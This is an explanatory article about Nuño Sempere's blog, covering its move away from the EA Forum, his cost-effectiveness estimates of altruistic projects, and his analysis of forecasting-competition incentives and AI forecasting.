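# Measure is unceasing: the history and themes of Nuño Sempere's blog

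## From forum posts to an independent blog

*Measure is unceasing* is the personal blog of Nuño Sempere, a Spanish forecaster and researcher. Most of its posts are about estimating things, such as what a charity is worth, how likely an event is, or whether an institution spends its money well. Others are about programming, philosophy or US tax forms. The blog grew out of effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and movement about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Before starting the blog, Sempere published mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs. Some pieces went to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI with many of the same readers.

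According to his EA Forum profile, Sempere dropped out of a degree in maths and philosophy, learned some development economics, and helped run the European Summer Program on Rationality in five of the six years from 2017 to 2022. In 2020 he had a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and then received a grant for independent research on forecasting. He next worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that works on estimation, where he built Metaforecast, a search tool for predictions from many platforms. He also did work for the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which came to nothing when FTX collapsed in 2022. After leaving QURI in 2023, he set up a consultancy and used its profits to start Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes and publishes weekly risk reports with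 probabilities. He forecasts with Samotsvety, a group that won the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition by a wide margin.

### The early site and the newsletter

The first version of Sempere's site, at nunosempere.github.io, was closer to a list of links than to a blog. Lines in its index date from edits Sempere made between September and November 2020. By about autumn 2021 the site had dozens of entries, and nearly all the research entries linked to the EA Forum, LessWrong, or a Substack newsletter. The pages hosted on the site itself, many of them in Spanish, included essays on philosophy, notes on accents and rhetorical terms, and a reading of a poem by Rubén Darío. The literature section ended with a link to an older Spanish blog about books.

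Sempere's most regular writing was his monthly newsletter on forecasting and prediction markets, which he published on Substack and the EA Forum. An April 2020 Forum post titled "What happened in forecasting in March 2020", marked as an experiment, seems to have been its prototype. The newsletter gained what Sempere calls "a few thousand subscribers", giving him a mailing list outside the Forum well before the blog had one. He later abandoned the newsletter but has since restarted it.

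### When the blog began

The dates in the blog's archive don't reliably show when the blog began. The archive lists 28 entries for 2021, including twelve newsletter issues, each with a date and an address at nunosempere.com. But the old site's index from about autumn 2021 links to the Forum for several of these pieces, including *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, which the blog's archive dates to 24 June 2021. If a copy had already existed on Sempere's own domain, he would presumably have linked to it. He probably copied the Forum posts to the blog later and kept their original dates.

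Better evidence comes from *NunoSempere's Quick takes* (2020), a thread of short posts that Sempere opened on the Forum in March 2020. On 7 April 2022 he shared a chart of grants there and said it was also "on my blog". A note on infinite ethics from 20 May is labelled "First posted on", followed by the blog's address, so by then he was posting to the blog before the Forum. On 29 July he told readers that he had been blogging at nunosempere.com "for the past few months". That puts the start of the standalone blog in the first months of 2022, no later than the first week of April.

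The blog took longer to become something readers could follow without the Forum. On 8 November 2022 Sempere wrote that the Forum's switch to a Creative Commons licence had made him notice how much he depended on the Forum to distribute his writing. He had therefore added comments, an email newsletter and an RSS feed to the blog, which he said he "arguably" should have done years ago.

### Why leave the Forum

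Sempere's earliest statement of his motives is in a technical manual, *How to create an autarchic website*. In a comic German accent, he rejects another guide's advice that new bloggers use Substack or a hosted service. His priorities, in order, are "uncensorability", the ability to add degrees of privacy and paranoia, control over the whole software stack, and modern comforts. The manual is undated, but one of its examples, the Canadian government's treatment of protesting truckers, dates from early 2022. The other examples are GitHub's ban on a video-downloading program and a lawsuit over a company's use of copyright claims to get critical tweets taken down. At this stage he was worried about hosting companies and governments, and none of his examples involves effective altruism.

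The instructions run from choosing a password manager to configuring a web server. The reader registers a domain with Njalla, a company founded by internet activists, rents a server from it, and installs werc, a minimalist system for building websites. Sempere concludes only that the result should be safe enough for "slightly edgy content", and thinks services such as WordPress would probably give way under outside pressure. The title of the earlier draft included the words "the easy way", which Sempere later removed.

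A year later, on 8 April 2023, Sempere (2023) used *General discussion thread* to invite readers to talk on his blog instead of the Forum, with no registration. The Forum had been his preferred place for discussion, he wrote, but it had become "more censorious". Moderators had banned people he liked, and had just banned someone over an April Fools' post that he would have considered fair game. He thought they were much more willing than he was to give up some of the pursuit of truth for fewer rough edges. He allowed that this might be necessary for a community with enemies, and thought it quite possible that he too would start out in favour of uncensored speech and then decide against it.

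The moderators published their own account of what is almost certainly the same ban. According to *Postmortem on mod action on the April fools post* (2023), a new anonymous user posted "A modest proposal for women in EA" on the morning of 2 April. The first moderator to look at it took it for tasteless satire about ignored reports of sexual assault, and left it up for fear of censoring criticism. Eleven and a half hours after the post appeared, the team had removed it and banned the user. By then, 55 downvotes had pushed its score to −185. The moderator called letting the post through a mistake, and added that the team's general approach was to let votes hide bad content and to "actively remove content very rarely". The case is a weak example of eager censorship, since the moderators were slow to act because they were reluctant to censor.

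Figures from before the dispute also suggest that moderators acted infrequently. When another user complained that moderation had become intense, a reply in *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense* listed what moderators had done, apart from handling spam, since the site's relaunch at the end of 2018. Over roughly two and a half years, the list included a three-month ban and 26 private messages to users whose activity broke or nearly broke the rules. Seven of those messages concerned rude language. In October 2023, Sempere (2023) came to agree about the frequency in *Brief thoughts on CEA’s stewardship of the EA Forum*. He went back through the log of moderators' comments, found that their actions "seem infrequent", and supposed that he had remembered the bans because he liked the people. Cheng, a member of the team that runs the site, gave her own views in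 *Some quick responses to Nuño’s article about EA Forum stewardship*. She appreciated the article and defended the Forum's efforts to be accessible, but skipped the moderation section because she had not been involved in that work.

The disagreement is about a handful of people and how to treat them. In March 2024, under the Forum copy of Sempere's *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), a user called JWS looked up the comments behind Sempere's examples and found the commenters "incredibly rude" and not especially truth-seeking. Sempere replied that JWS had picked the weakest example, and pointed to a long-standing contributor who had a bad day, met with little empathy and left. Three months later, Sempere proposed temporarily stopping valued members from posting when they behave uncharacteristically badly, then checking on them a week or a few weeks later. One reader was surprised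 because they hadn't thought the Forum gave long bans for first offences. Another was glad that moderators warn people who are getting ruder.

Sempere's proposal seems humane and is much milder than "uncensorability". He accepts that someone has to step in, but wants them to use discretion in favour of people with a record of good work, which a small community can manage more easily than a large one. JWS's point still holds, though, because other users have to read the rude comments in the meantime.

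Moderation cannot fully explain the move, because the blog was about a year old when the April 2023 thread appeared. Sempere's more lasting argument was about control of an audience. In the October 2023 post he advised Forum users to build an audience on Substack or their own blog, and to cross-post to the Forum if they liked. He wrote that an independent outlet "costs you little" and works as a hedge. In March 2024 he wrote that the Forum gives researchers more readers in the short term but less control in the long term, which he judged a bad tradeoff. Early on, he had found friendly exchanges under his posts "hugely motivating". He thought newcomers were less likely to get them now that banners and pinned posts steered readers elsewhere.

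Leaving the Forum also meant giving up a growing audience. In the same discussion, Habryka, who works on LessWrong, pointed out that the Forum had about eight times as many active users as at the start of the period Sempere was complaining about.

### The alternative front end and the cost of self-hosting

Before leaving the Forum, Sempere tried changing how it looked. In February 2023 he shared a few lines of styling code that made its pages cleaner. In April he announced forum.nunosempere.com, a separate front end that shows the Forum's posts and comments in a plainer design. In the announcement, which was on the blog's front page at the end of 2024 (Sempere, 2024), he called the design "soothing" and admitted that it did much less than the original. It had no front page, and users could not vote or comment. He later added a list of posts with a minimum-score filter. The front end removed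 the clutter for people who only wanted to read, but every post still came from the Forum, so it did not address moderation or his dependence on the Forum. In 2024 Sempere recalled that he had first written his own front end and then "ended up just switching" to the blog, but the blog predated the front end and for a time he used both.

An independent outlet costs little money but takes work to maintain. The server in the self-hosting guide costs $15 a month, compared with $5 for the ordinary commercial one Sempere used before. The guide warns of bugs and of a configuration that still needs "tweaking and debugging", and asks readers to document it better. A private search engine that Sempere runs for friends and readers has broken down about once every six months. In November 2026, a notice on his software page said that he had taken down his code server because of "recent waves of cyberattacks",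 so some links might not work. The guide to uncensorable publishing was on that server. A writer who follows the October 2023 advice to open a Substack avoids nearly all of this work but depends on Substack.

### Who reads it

Nobody has published visitor numbers for nunosempere.com, so its readership has to be estimated from indirect evidence, most of which is about something other than the blog.

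Sempere has received attention from Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog. In December 2021 Alexander awarded him $10,000 to continue work on Metaforecast and a bot for tracking predictions. The announcement, as quoted in an index of Alexander's blog, mentions the monthly newsletter and reports that people in forecasting "really appreciated" Sempere's work. It probably sent some readers to the newsletter, though no count exists. The standalone blog had probably not started yet. The index lists six appearances by Sempere up to April 2026, including the award and three notices for local meetups. In the other two, articles on bird flu and on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Alexander draws on Sempere and Sentinel as forecasters. This is good evidence of Sempere's standing among people who follow forecasting, but it doesn't show much about who reads his essays.

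The March 2024 Forum cross-post of *Unflattering aspects*, which gathered links to several of Sempere's critical posts, scored 192 and drew more than forty comments. Sempere had asked people to comment on the blog instead. A few did, and at least one posted in both places, but there was still a long argument on the Forum, much of it about what the Forum costs. The piece had appeared on the blog on 5 March, ten days before the cross-post. Sempere explained that he had worried about sounding "a bit unhinged", so he showed it to friends, published it without much publicity, and shared it widely only after several readers said it matched their own impressions.

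A score of 192 does not measure readership, for reasons Sempere had given in November 2020. Votes on the two forums track impact badly, he wrote, because accessible posts and well-known authors get more of them, posts that invite argument over trivia do well, and scores inflate as a site grows. A well-known author's criticism of a movement, posted on that movement's own forum, benefits from most of these effects. When Sempere announced the blog on the same forum in July 2022, the post scored 6.

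The only comparison across platforms dates from October 2025, when Sempere was arguing that people who build tools around EA neglect distribution. His example was an interview with a drone expert about AI in warfare, which had 169 views on the EA Forum, about 3,000 on Substack, 17,000 on Reddit and 31,000 on Twitter. The Forum accounted for roughly a third of one per cent of the total. This gives some support to publishing elsewhere, but platforms count views differently, and a view on Twitter may be no more than a glance while scrolling. Drone warfare also interests more people than most of what Sempere writes about. The comparison doesn't include the blog, and Sempere controls the other large platforms no more than he controls the Forum. The figures therefore support spreading work widely, but they don't show whether readers will come to a self-hosted site.

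I would guess from all this that the blog has a small, expert readership, with occasional bursts when a post is widely shared. Sempere seems content with something like that, at least for his software. On his software page, he describes his recent work as giving up "accessibility and public reach for simplicity, speed and soothingness".

### Recent activity

Posting was already slowing before 2025. The blog's front page lists 24 posts from 20 March to the end of 2023, but only eight from all of 2024. The newest, a short memo on why frameworks for predicting AI keep failing, is dated 4 December 2024. It was still at the top in a copy of the page stored in March 2026, so the blog may have paused, or the copy may have been out of date.

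Much of Sempere's writing in the meantime appeared on the Forum. In August and September 2025 he posted summaries of Sentinel's weekly reports there, one of which scored 70. He added a reading list for a new Sentinel employee in November and an April Fools' risk alert in 2026. As of October 2026, his Forum profile still includes a note that he now posts his research and thoughts at nunosempere.com, along with the addresses for the mailing list and RSS feed.

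## Estimating the value of altruistic projects

Sempere has spent much of his research estimating how much good altruistic projects do. His central claim is that rough estimates with honest ranges can show which of two projects does more good, even in areas where donors usually rely on judgement. For example, if one charity buys a year of healthy life for between $90 and $800, and another for between $1,300 and $290,000, a donor can choose between them without knowing either cost precisely.

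On an old index of his work, Sempere separated this "estimation (of values)" from forecasting, which estimates probabilities. The first applications to EA's own spending came in 2021. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* reviewed past recipients of grants from an EA fund, and *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* covered groups focused on the long-run future. Sempere placed both in a Forum series called "Estimating Value", alongside smaller experiments on prize-winning Forum posts and one researcher's output.

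### The criminal justice review

*A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (June 2022) was a larger test. It estimated, in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), what Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in EA, had achieved by giving about $200 million to US criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. One QALY is one year of life in full health. Sempere wrote the models in Squiggle, QURI's programming language for calculating with ranges and probability distributions instead of single numbers. Typing "2B to 20B" in Squiggle creates a distribution with 90% of its probability between those values.

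Sempere modelled a nationwide reform that would change how many people the US imprisons. He also modelled the closure of Rikers, a large and notoriously bad jail in New York, as an example of an unusually promising campaign.

| Input | Systemic reform | Closing Rikers |
|---|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5–2.5 million | 5,000–10,000 |
| Reduction in that number | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| QALYs lost per year of imprisonment | 0.2–6 | 0.2–6 |
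| Years by which funding brings the change forward | 5–50 | 5–20 |
| Chance of success | 1–10% | 7–50% |
| Share of credit, after other funders and activists' labour | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| Cost | $2–20 billion | $5–15 million |

Multiplying everything except the cost gives the QALYs gained, and dividing the cost by that figure gives the cost per QALY. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, systemic reform gains about 325,000 QALYs for $6.3 billion, or a little over $19,000 per QALY. By setting the upper limit at 6 QALYs lost per year of imprisonment, Sempere allowed for the possibility that prison is far worse than being dead.

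He compared these results with estimates for two global health charities. In his model, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, saves a life for $3,000 to $10,000, and each person saved lives another 30 to 70 years, with each year worth 0.2 to 1 QALY. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, doubles someone's consumption for a year for roughly $120 to $960. Sempere valued each doubling at 0.2 to 1.3 QALYs.

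| Option | Expected cost per expected QALY | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic reform | $8,160 | $1,300–$290,000 |
| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200–$19,000 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160–$2,700 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90–$800 |

The ranges for systemic reform and bednets do not overlap. Sempere considered this good news for the method, because even very uncertain estimates had produced a ranking. If his inputs are right, there is less than a 1% chance that systemic reform is cheaper than bednets. The comparison between Rikers and GiveDirectly is much less clear, because their expected costs differ by about a fifth and nearly all of GiveDirectly's range lies within the range for Rikers.

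### The wrong average

The first version of the review gave the average cost of systemic reform as $76,000 per QALY. Readers objected that Sempere had averaged the wrong quantity. He had divided cost by QALYs in each possible outcome and then averaged the ratios, so outcomes in which reform achieves almost nothing, making each QALY extremely expensive, dominated the result.

Suppose a $100 grant has an equal chance of buying 1 QALY or 100 QALYs. A donor who makes many such grants gets an average of 50.5 QALYs for each $100, so a QALY costs that donor about $1.98. Averaging the two possible costs per QALY, $100 and $1, would wrongly give $50.50.

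On 22 June Sempere added a correction that divides the expected cost by the expected number of QALYs. The estimated cost per QALY fell from $76,000 to $8,160 for systemic reform, from about $5,000 to $837 for the Rikers campaign, and from about $900 to $690 for GiveDirectly. The order stayed the same, but he now called GiveDirectly only "better" than the Rikers campaign, rather than "much better in expectation". The following month, one reader described the general problem in *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* (2022), using an example in which $10,000 saves 1, 100 or 199 lives with equal probability. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives gives $100 per life, while averaging the three possible costs per life gives about $3,400.

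Sempere recommended looking at the ranges instead of the averages. His own mistake supports that advice, because correcting it left the ranges unchanged but reduced the headline number by a factor of nine.

### Recidivism and prison costs

Sempere listed several factors missing from his main models, including the productivity of people outside prison and lobbying by opponents of reform. He thought the models' weakest points were that they left out what the US pays to keep people in prison and the crimes that released prisoners might commit. An appendix adds rough numbers for both. On average, its inputs imply that keeping one person out of prison for a year saves about $35,000 and leads to about $7,000 worth of crime. At the appendix's rate of $50,000 per QALY, the savings are worth 0.7 QALYs and the crime is equivalent to losing 0.14, while the year of freedom itself is worth about 1.9.

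In the appendix, Sempere also defined an input for how many crimes a released prisoner commits before being caught again, from 1 to 10, but mistakenly left it out of the formula. Including it raises the estimated harm from crime to about 0.55 QALYs, which cancels most of the savings. In both versions, the two omissions matter less than the guess about how bad prison is.

Longer-term effects on crime are harder to dismiss. A report that Open Philanthropy commissioned concluded that, at current margins, imprisoning more people does not reduce crime. Sempere gave it almost no weight when judging systemic reform, because its evidence covers small changes over short periods, and he suspected that much lighter sentences would raise crime over a generation. He admitted that his unfamiliarity with the research was one of the review's main weaknesses. He also cited San Francisco as a place where crime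 rose, but later added a note pointing to a reader's comment that disputed the figures. If reform had a 25% chance of doing as much harm as he expected it to do good, its expected benefit would fall by half.

### Open Philanthropy's reply and the movement-building objection

Open Philanthropy had already reached the same ranking. Chloe Cockburn, who led the criminal justice programme, said in a 2020 interview that the foundation valued the programme at about a quarter of the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In November 2021, seven months before the review, *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) announced that Cockburn's team would become a separate fund called Just Impact, and explained that global aid offered more good per dollar. Open Philanthropy now lists the fund's launch grant as $52 million over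 three and a half years. The dispute was therefore about how large the gap was (a factor of 4 in the foundation's estimate and 33 in Sempere's comparison with bednets) and how quickly the foundation should have acted on it.

Sempere objected that about half of the $200 million came after a 2019 post in which Open Philanthropy said that GiveWell's charities were becoming hard to beat. The foundation replied in a comment on the Forum copy of Sempere's review. It said that its criminal justice budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, apart from the grant to Just Impact, and that spending appeared to jump in 2019 only because it records multi-year grants in full in their first year. It said it had also left the field slowly and deliberately, so that future grantees and staff would not fear sudden cuts. Sempere still wondered why it had made so many multi-year grants at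 that time.

Leverage was also one of the foundation's reasons for the Just Impact grant. If the new fund raised much more money from other donors, it could do enough good to justify a grant that would otherwise fall below the foundation's standard. Another reader recalled that in 2014 the conservative Koch network had begun to support reform, so a small push might have seemed enough to win a national compromise. Congress did not pass a limited bill until the end of 2018.

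Some readers thought QALYs were the wrong measure for a programme meant to build a movement. One, who had worked with the criminal justice team for about four months, wrote that the field barely existed in 2015 and had attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other funders by 2021, and thought it was too early for a reliable verdict. The point about timing is fair, and it suggests giving the chance of success a very wide range. But the movement's purpose is still to get people out of prison, and Sempere's systemic model already includes a small chance of a very large reduction. A funder that refuses to make such estimates has no way to choose between this movement and another.

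A more damaging objection came from a commenter who accepted the model but changed two of its inputs. The commenter, who had worked on reform and disclosed significant funding from Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the US incarceration rate had fallen by 20% between 2008 and 2019. In 2015 the commenter would have guessed that $500 million to $5 billion had a 5% to 50% chance of achieving Sempere's reduction. With those numbers, systemic reform costs about $410 per QALY, which is better than GiveDirectly and nearly as good as bednets. Sempere answered that only a fall beyond what would have happened anyway should count. That reply weakens the commenter's evidence, especially as the decline began five years before the first grants, but it doesn't establish Sempere's estimate of a 1% to 10% chance.

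Someone at Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, also thought his cost estimates were far too high. Its researchers typically expect a policy campaign to cost $1 million to $1.5 million and to have a 10% to 50% chance of success. Sempere replied that Charity Entrepreneurship chooses campaigns because they are easy to win, whereas US prison reform is politically contentious. That seems right, but no one in the discussion had a good way to estimate what a large political change costs. The model's ranges reflect Sempere's uncertainty about his own guesses, and another informed person's ranges can lie mostly outside them. His colleague Ozzie Gooen found the estimates interesting but said he wouldn't be surprised if other smart people came up with quite different ones.

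### Sharing credit

If Just Impact draws in other donors, Open Philanthropy can claim some credit for the good their money does, but it isn't obvious how much. Sempere had worked on this problem in earlier posts, including *Shapley Values: Better Than Counterfactuals*. The usual counterfactual method compares what happened with what would have happened without a given contributor. In one of Sempere's cases, a project fails if any of its four parties is missing. Each party can then truthfully claim that the whole benefit depended on it, and the four claims add up to four times the benefit.

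Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the benefit into shares that add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If a project needs all four of its contributors, only the last to join adds any value. Each comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit.

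The method also corrects undercounting. If either of two donors would have paid for a whole project alone, each gets zero counterfactual credit, even though their money made the project happen. The Shapley value gives each of them half. For leverage, this method implies that if Just Impact's work requires both Open Philanthropy's grant and another donor's, neither funder should count all of the results.

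Shapley values are hard to calculate because they require estimating what every combination of contributors would have achieved. Four contributors have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. If everyone else's decisions are already fixed, a donor choosing where to give still needs the counterfactual. Shapley values are more useful when several funders with similar goals plan together or divide credit afterwards. Sempere made an online calculator for them and later named his consultancy Shapley Maximizers.

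### Fixed budgets for each cause

In the criminal justice review, Sempere suspected that "worldview diversification" had made Open Philanthropy slower to notice a weak programme. The foundation divides its money among several outlooks on what matters most, such as helping people alive today or protecting the long-run future, instead of giving it all to whichever looks best. He thought this had become a kind of peace pact that discouraged comparisons between causes. In principle, worldview diversification gave no reason to avoid comparing criminal justice with global health, because both belonged to the same portfolio.

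The following spring, *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) made a more precise objection. Its example is a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. This year, the last dollar in the animal budget buys 2 units of animal welfare, and the last dollar in the human budget buys 1 unit of human welfare. Next year the opportunities change, and the same dollars buy 1 animal unit and 2 human units. Moving a dollar from humans to animals this year gains 2 animal units and loses 1 human unit. Moving a dollar back next year gains 2 human units and loses 1 animal unit. The funder ends up with one more unit of each for the same total spending.

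Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, because it makes something better and nothing worse. The funder can see that it should make the swap without deciding how much an animal matters compared with a human. Sempere preferred a more ambitious remedy, in which funders would estimate the relative value of work in different causes and keep adjusting their budgets until the last dollar did equal good in each. He conceded that such comparisons were not yet possible, since methods were "very rudimentary" for work on the long-run future, but he thought a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could develop better ones for less than $10 million. He also admitted that he knew little about Open Philanthropy's inner workings and had written the post mostly because he was annoyed.

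The obvious fix is to let the worldviews trade with each other. Sempere accepted that this would solve the problem but called such solutions "hacks", because the exchange rate would depend on who bargained harder. Commenting on the Forum copy of Sempere's post, MichaelStJules favoured a version in which each moral theory has a representative who gets money in proportion to how plausible the funder finds the theory, and who may trade or borrow.

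Richard Ngo, another commenter, suggested an even simpler fix. The same problem arises within a single worldview if its budget is fixed each year, and saving or borrowing across years solves it. In the example, animal spending would rise by a dollar this year and fall by a dollar next year, and human spending would do the reverse. Both causes would gain one unit without any trade or exchange rate. Sempere replied "Good point!" but still wanted relative values to be consistent. Ngo was also wary of loans between worldviews, because people who grew more alarmed about AI every year might keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and never repay it. That would undermine the purpose of separate budgets, which is to protect each cause in case another worldview turns out to be badly wrong.

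The flaw is real, but it comes from fixed yearly budgets, and a funder can remove it without comparing animals with humans. So the case for estimating values across causes has to rest on something else. Sempere answered that Open Philanthropy's money came from one person, who could reflect on how much each outcome mattered to him. MichaelStJules replied that this assumed away the hard part, since one person may hold several moral views with no common scale between them.

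Sempere tried a comparison of this kind in May 2023, using a new QURI tool. He estimated the relative value of a healthy year of life for a fish, chicken, pig and cow, then used the results to value Animal Charity Evaluators' top charities. He offered this as an alternative to the group's scoring rubric.

### Why the work found few users

By July 2023 Sempere had left QURI and was disappointed with what the work had achieved. In *Some melancholy about the value of my work*, Sempere (2023) wrote that the FTX Future Fund, which had used some of QURI's tools, no longer existed, and that Open Philanthropy had shown little interest in his "estimate everything" approach. He thought part of his mistake was doing work whose value depended on other people's decisions, without making sure they would make the right ones.

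Sempere had made the same mistake before. He had dropped out of university to design a randomised trial of the European Summer Program on Rationality, to find out whether the camp did enough good to justify expanding it. Whether to run the trial was up to other people. The organisers randomised some students, but nobody collected data before and after the camp, and the camp grew anyway.

The criminal justice review fits his diagnosis, since the decision it might have informed was already seven months old. Sempere planned to fix this by tying research to specific decisions and charging a high price, so that clients would be less likely to commission work and then waste it. He added that he didn't know how much other people's decisions mattered compared with the quality of his own work, and that their effect could be small. His former boss still saw value in this kind of estimation for individuals,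 if not for large organisations.

In the same post, Sempere wrote that he enjoyed programming in C because he could add a feature to his own browser without needing anyone's approval. Within three weeks he had published squiggle.c, a small library for running Squiggle-style estimates in C.

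## Forecasting and its limits

Sempere has had more success with forecasting than with estimating value. Forecasting brought him a newsletter audience, a place on a winning team and, eventually, Sentinel. In April 2023, he defined it as making predictions about future events, usually with numbers and usually to improve one's models of the world. His example was a 25% chance that Trump would be president in 2025. He wrote that it is easy to pretend to have a model of the world, or to have one that doesn't help. Numbers make the pretence harder to keep up. If one model gave Trump 25% and another gave 50%, his return to office doubled the second model's credibility relative to the first. Over many questions, a forecaster can drop the models that consistently do worse and refine the rest.

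### When honesty doesn't pay

This only works if forecasters write down what they believe. Many forecasting sites grade them with some version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Trump a 25% chance of winning would score 0.75², or about 0.56, if he won. On a single question the Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by giving their true probability. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that three leading sites, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, ran competitions that sometimes rewarded forecasters for doing something else.

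Prizes are the simplest case. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe an event is 60% likely, and a single prize goes to whoever is closest to the outcome. If all eleven say 60%, they split the prize and each gets about 9%. If ten say 60% and one says 100%, that person wins the whole prize 60% of the time. Yet the exaggerated forecast is less accurate on average, with an expected Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40, against 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the honest one. Saying 61% would also beat ten people who say 60% if the event happens, but a rival could then say 62%, and nobody can go higher than 100%. If another forecaster says 0% to win if the event doesn't happen, the nine honest forecasters never win.

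The temptation to distort forecasts shrinks as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament between 30 ordinary players and one who knew the true odds behind every question. When that player answered honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.46% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected from luck. Distorting one answer raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Both figures are the best results from many settings, so chance has probably inflated them a little. With about ten questions, distorting one answer gained much less. Another simulation compared four groups of forecasters on ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who pushed their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often, while honest skilled forecasters did so least often, behind even the unskilled.

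Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell also had a flaw in the score itself. They multiplied each Brier score by the share of the question's life during which the forecaster had an active prediction, but measured that life only up to the day the question resolved. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks; otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question, and a low forecast is costly. If it doesn't, they are 2/52 of the question, and a high forecast costs almost nothing. For the first two weeks, the forecaster does best by choosing the probability p that minimises

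0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

A forecaster who thinks an event is 10% likely can improve their expected score from 0.081 to 0.026 by reporting about 74% instead. Weighting scores by the question's planned length would remove this incentive to lie. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they already knew about the problem. They said they had raised it during the US intelligence tournament that made Good Judgment well known, but the other participants had voted to keep the scoring rule.

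Samotsvety won on CSET-Foretell, so Sempere had shown that one of his own group's main credentials came from a flawed contest. Everyone faced the same scoring rule, but the win is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be under a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen quote Misha Yagudin, one of the site's top forecasters, who commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come years later, when he wouldn't care. In a footnote, they disclose that one of them was Yagudin's teammate but didn't share that "amoral maximizing perspective to such an extent".

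Forecasters can make a prediction site less useful even if they always report their true beliefs. To protect an average Brier score of 0.09, a forecaster should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, because even someone who knew the exact probability would expect a worse score. These are often the questions people most need help with. Competitors also have little reason to explain their thinking. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered.

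One of the paper's fixes is to award prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that forecasters try to improve their expected score instead of trying to come first. The number of tickets is hard to set. If good forecasts earn few extra tickets, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if they earn too many, forecasters try to come first again. Paying a team for its joint accuracy would encourage members to share what they know. Paying individuals for improving the group's forecast would also encourage sharing, but organisers couldn't fix the size of the prize pool in advance.

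### The hurdles of forecasting AI

Some subjects would remain unpredictable even with better contests. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, written with early input from Yagudin, Sempere (2023) listed reasons why AI might be an especially bad fit for forecasting. Three years later, there is enough evidence to test several of them.

Sempere doubted that skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, which is slow when each question takes years. They may also pick up habits that later mislead them, such as expecting things to change slowly. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, people who say 0% have the better record. Practising on past events helps only partly. There is also little evidence on long-range forecasting. Philip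 Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting, wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits. Sempere contrasted this with a 2023 paper in which experts predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. He thought that "isn't terrible", but it's easy to score well where change is rare. A forecaster who always gives 8% to things that happen 8% of the time scores about 0.07.

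Later results mostly support him. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis cited Metaculus's review of its 152 resolved AI questions. The site's forecasts were significantly better than chance, but worse than its average across all subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, as did Todd, who had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. These errors are in the direction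 Sempere feared, but they all come from the same period of fast progress, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

He also thought AI forecasts were too detached from decisions. Someone thinking of founding a company can ask how often startups succeed, how often their friends' startups succeed, and what steps lie ahead, then compare the likely returns with a salary. (In September 2024, Sempere found that around half of US companies close by their fifth year.) Metaculus instead asked how many language-processing papers would appear by 2030. Sempere suggested asking whether a particular line of safety research would succeed, or whether a funder would renew a particular grant. He also found it more useful to study a topic and write a report with predictions in it than to make predictions alone. A month after making these criticisms, he published a list of AI questions that Open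 Philanthropy had commissioned.

Vague concepts are hard to forecast. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", or artificial general intelligence. If organisers leave such a term vague, forecasters answer different questions, but defining it precisely takes a lot of work. Even the price of computing power can be unclear, for instance when Nvidia and Microsoft invest $1 billion in a startup that pays it back to them for chips and data centres. Sempere favoured asking several overlapping questions and combining them into an index, though this costs more and can be dull for forecasters. Narrower milestones have since helped. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030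 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, so superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts.

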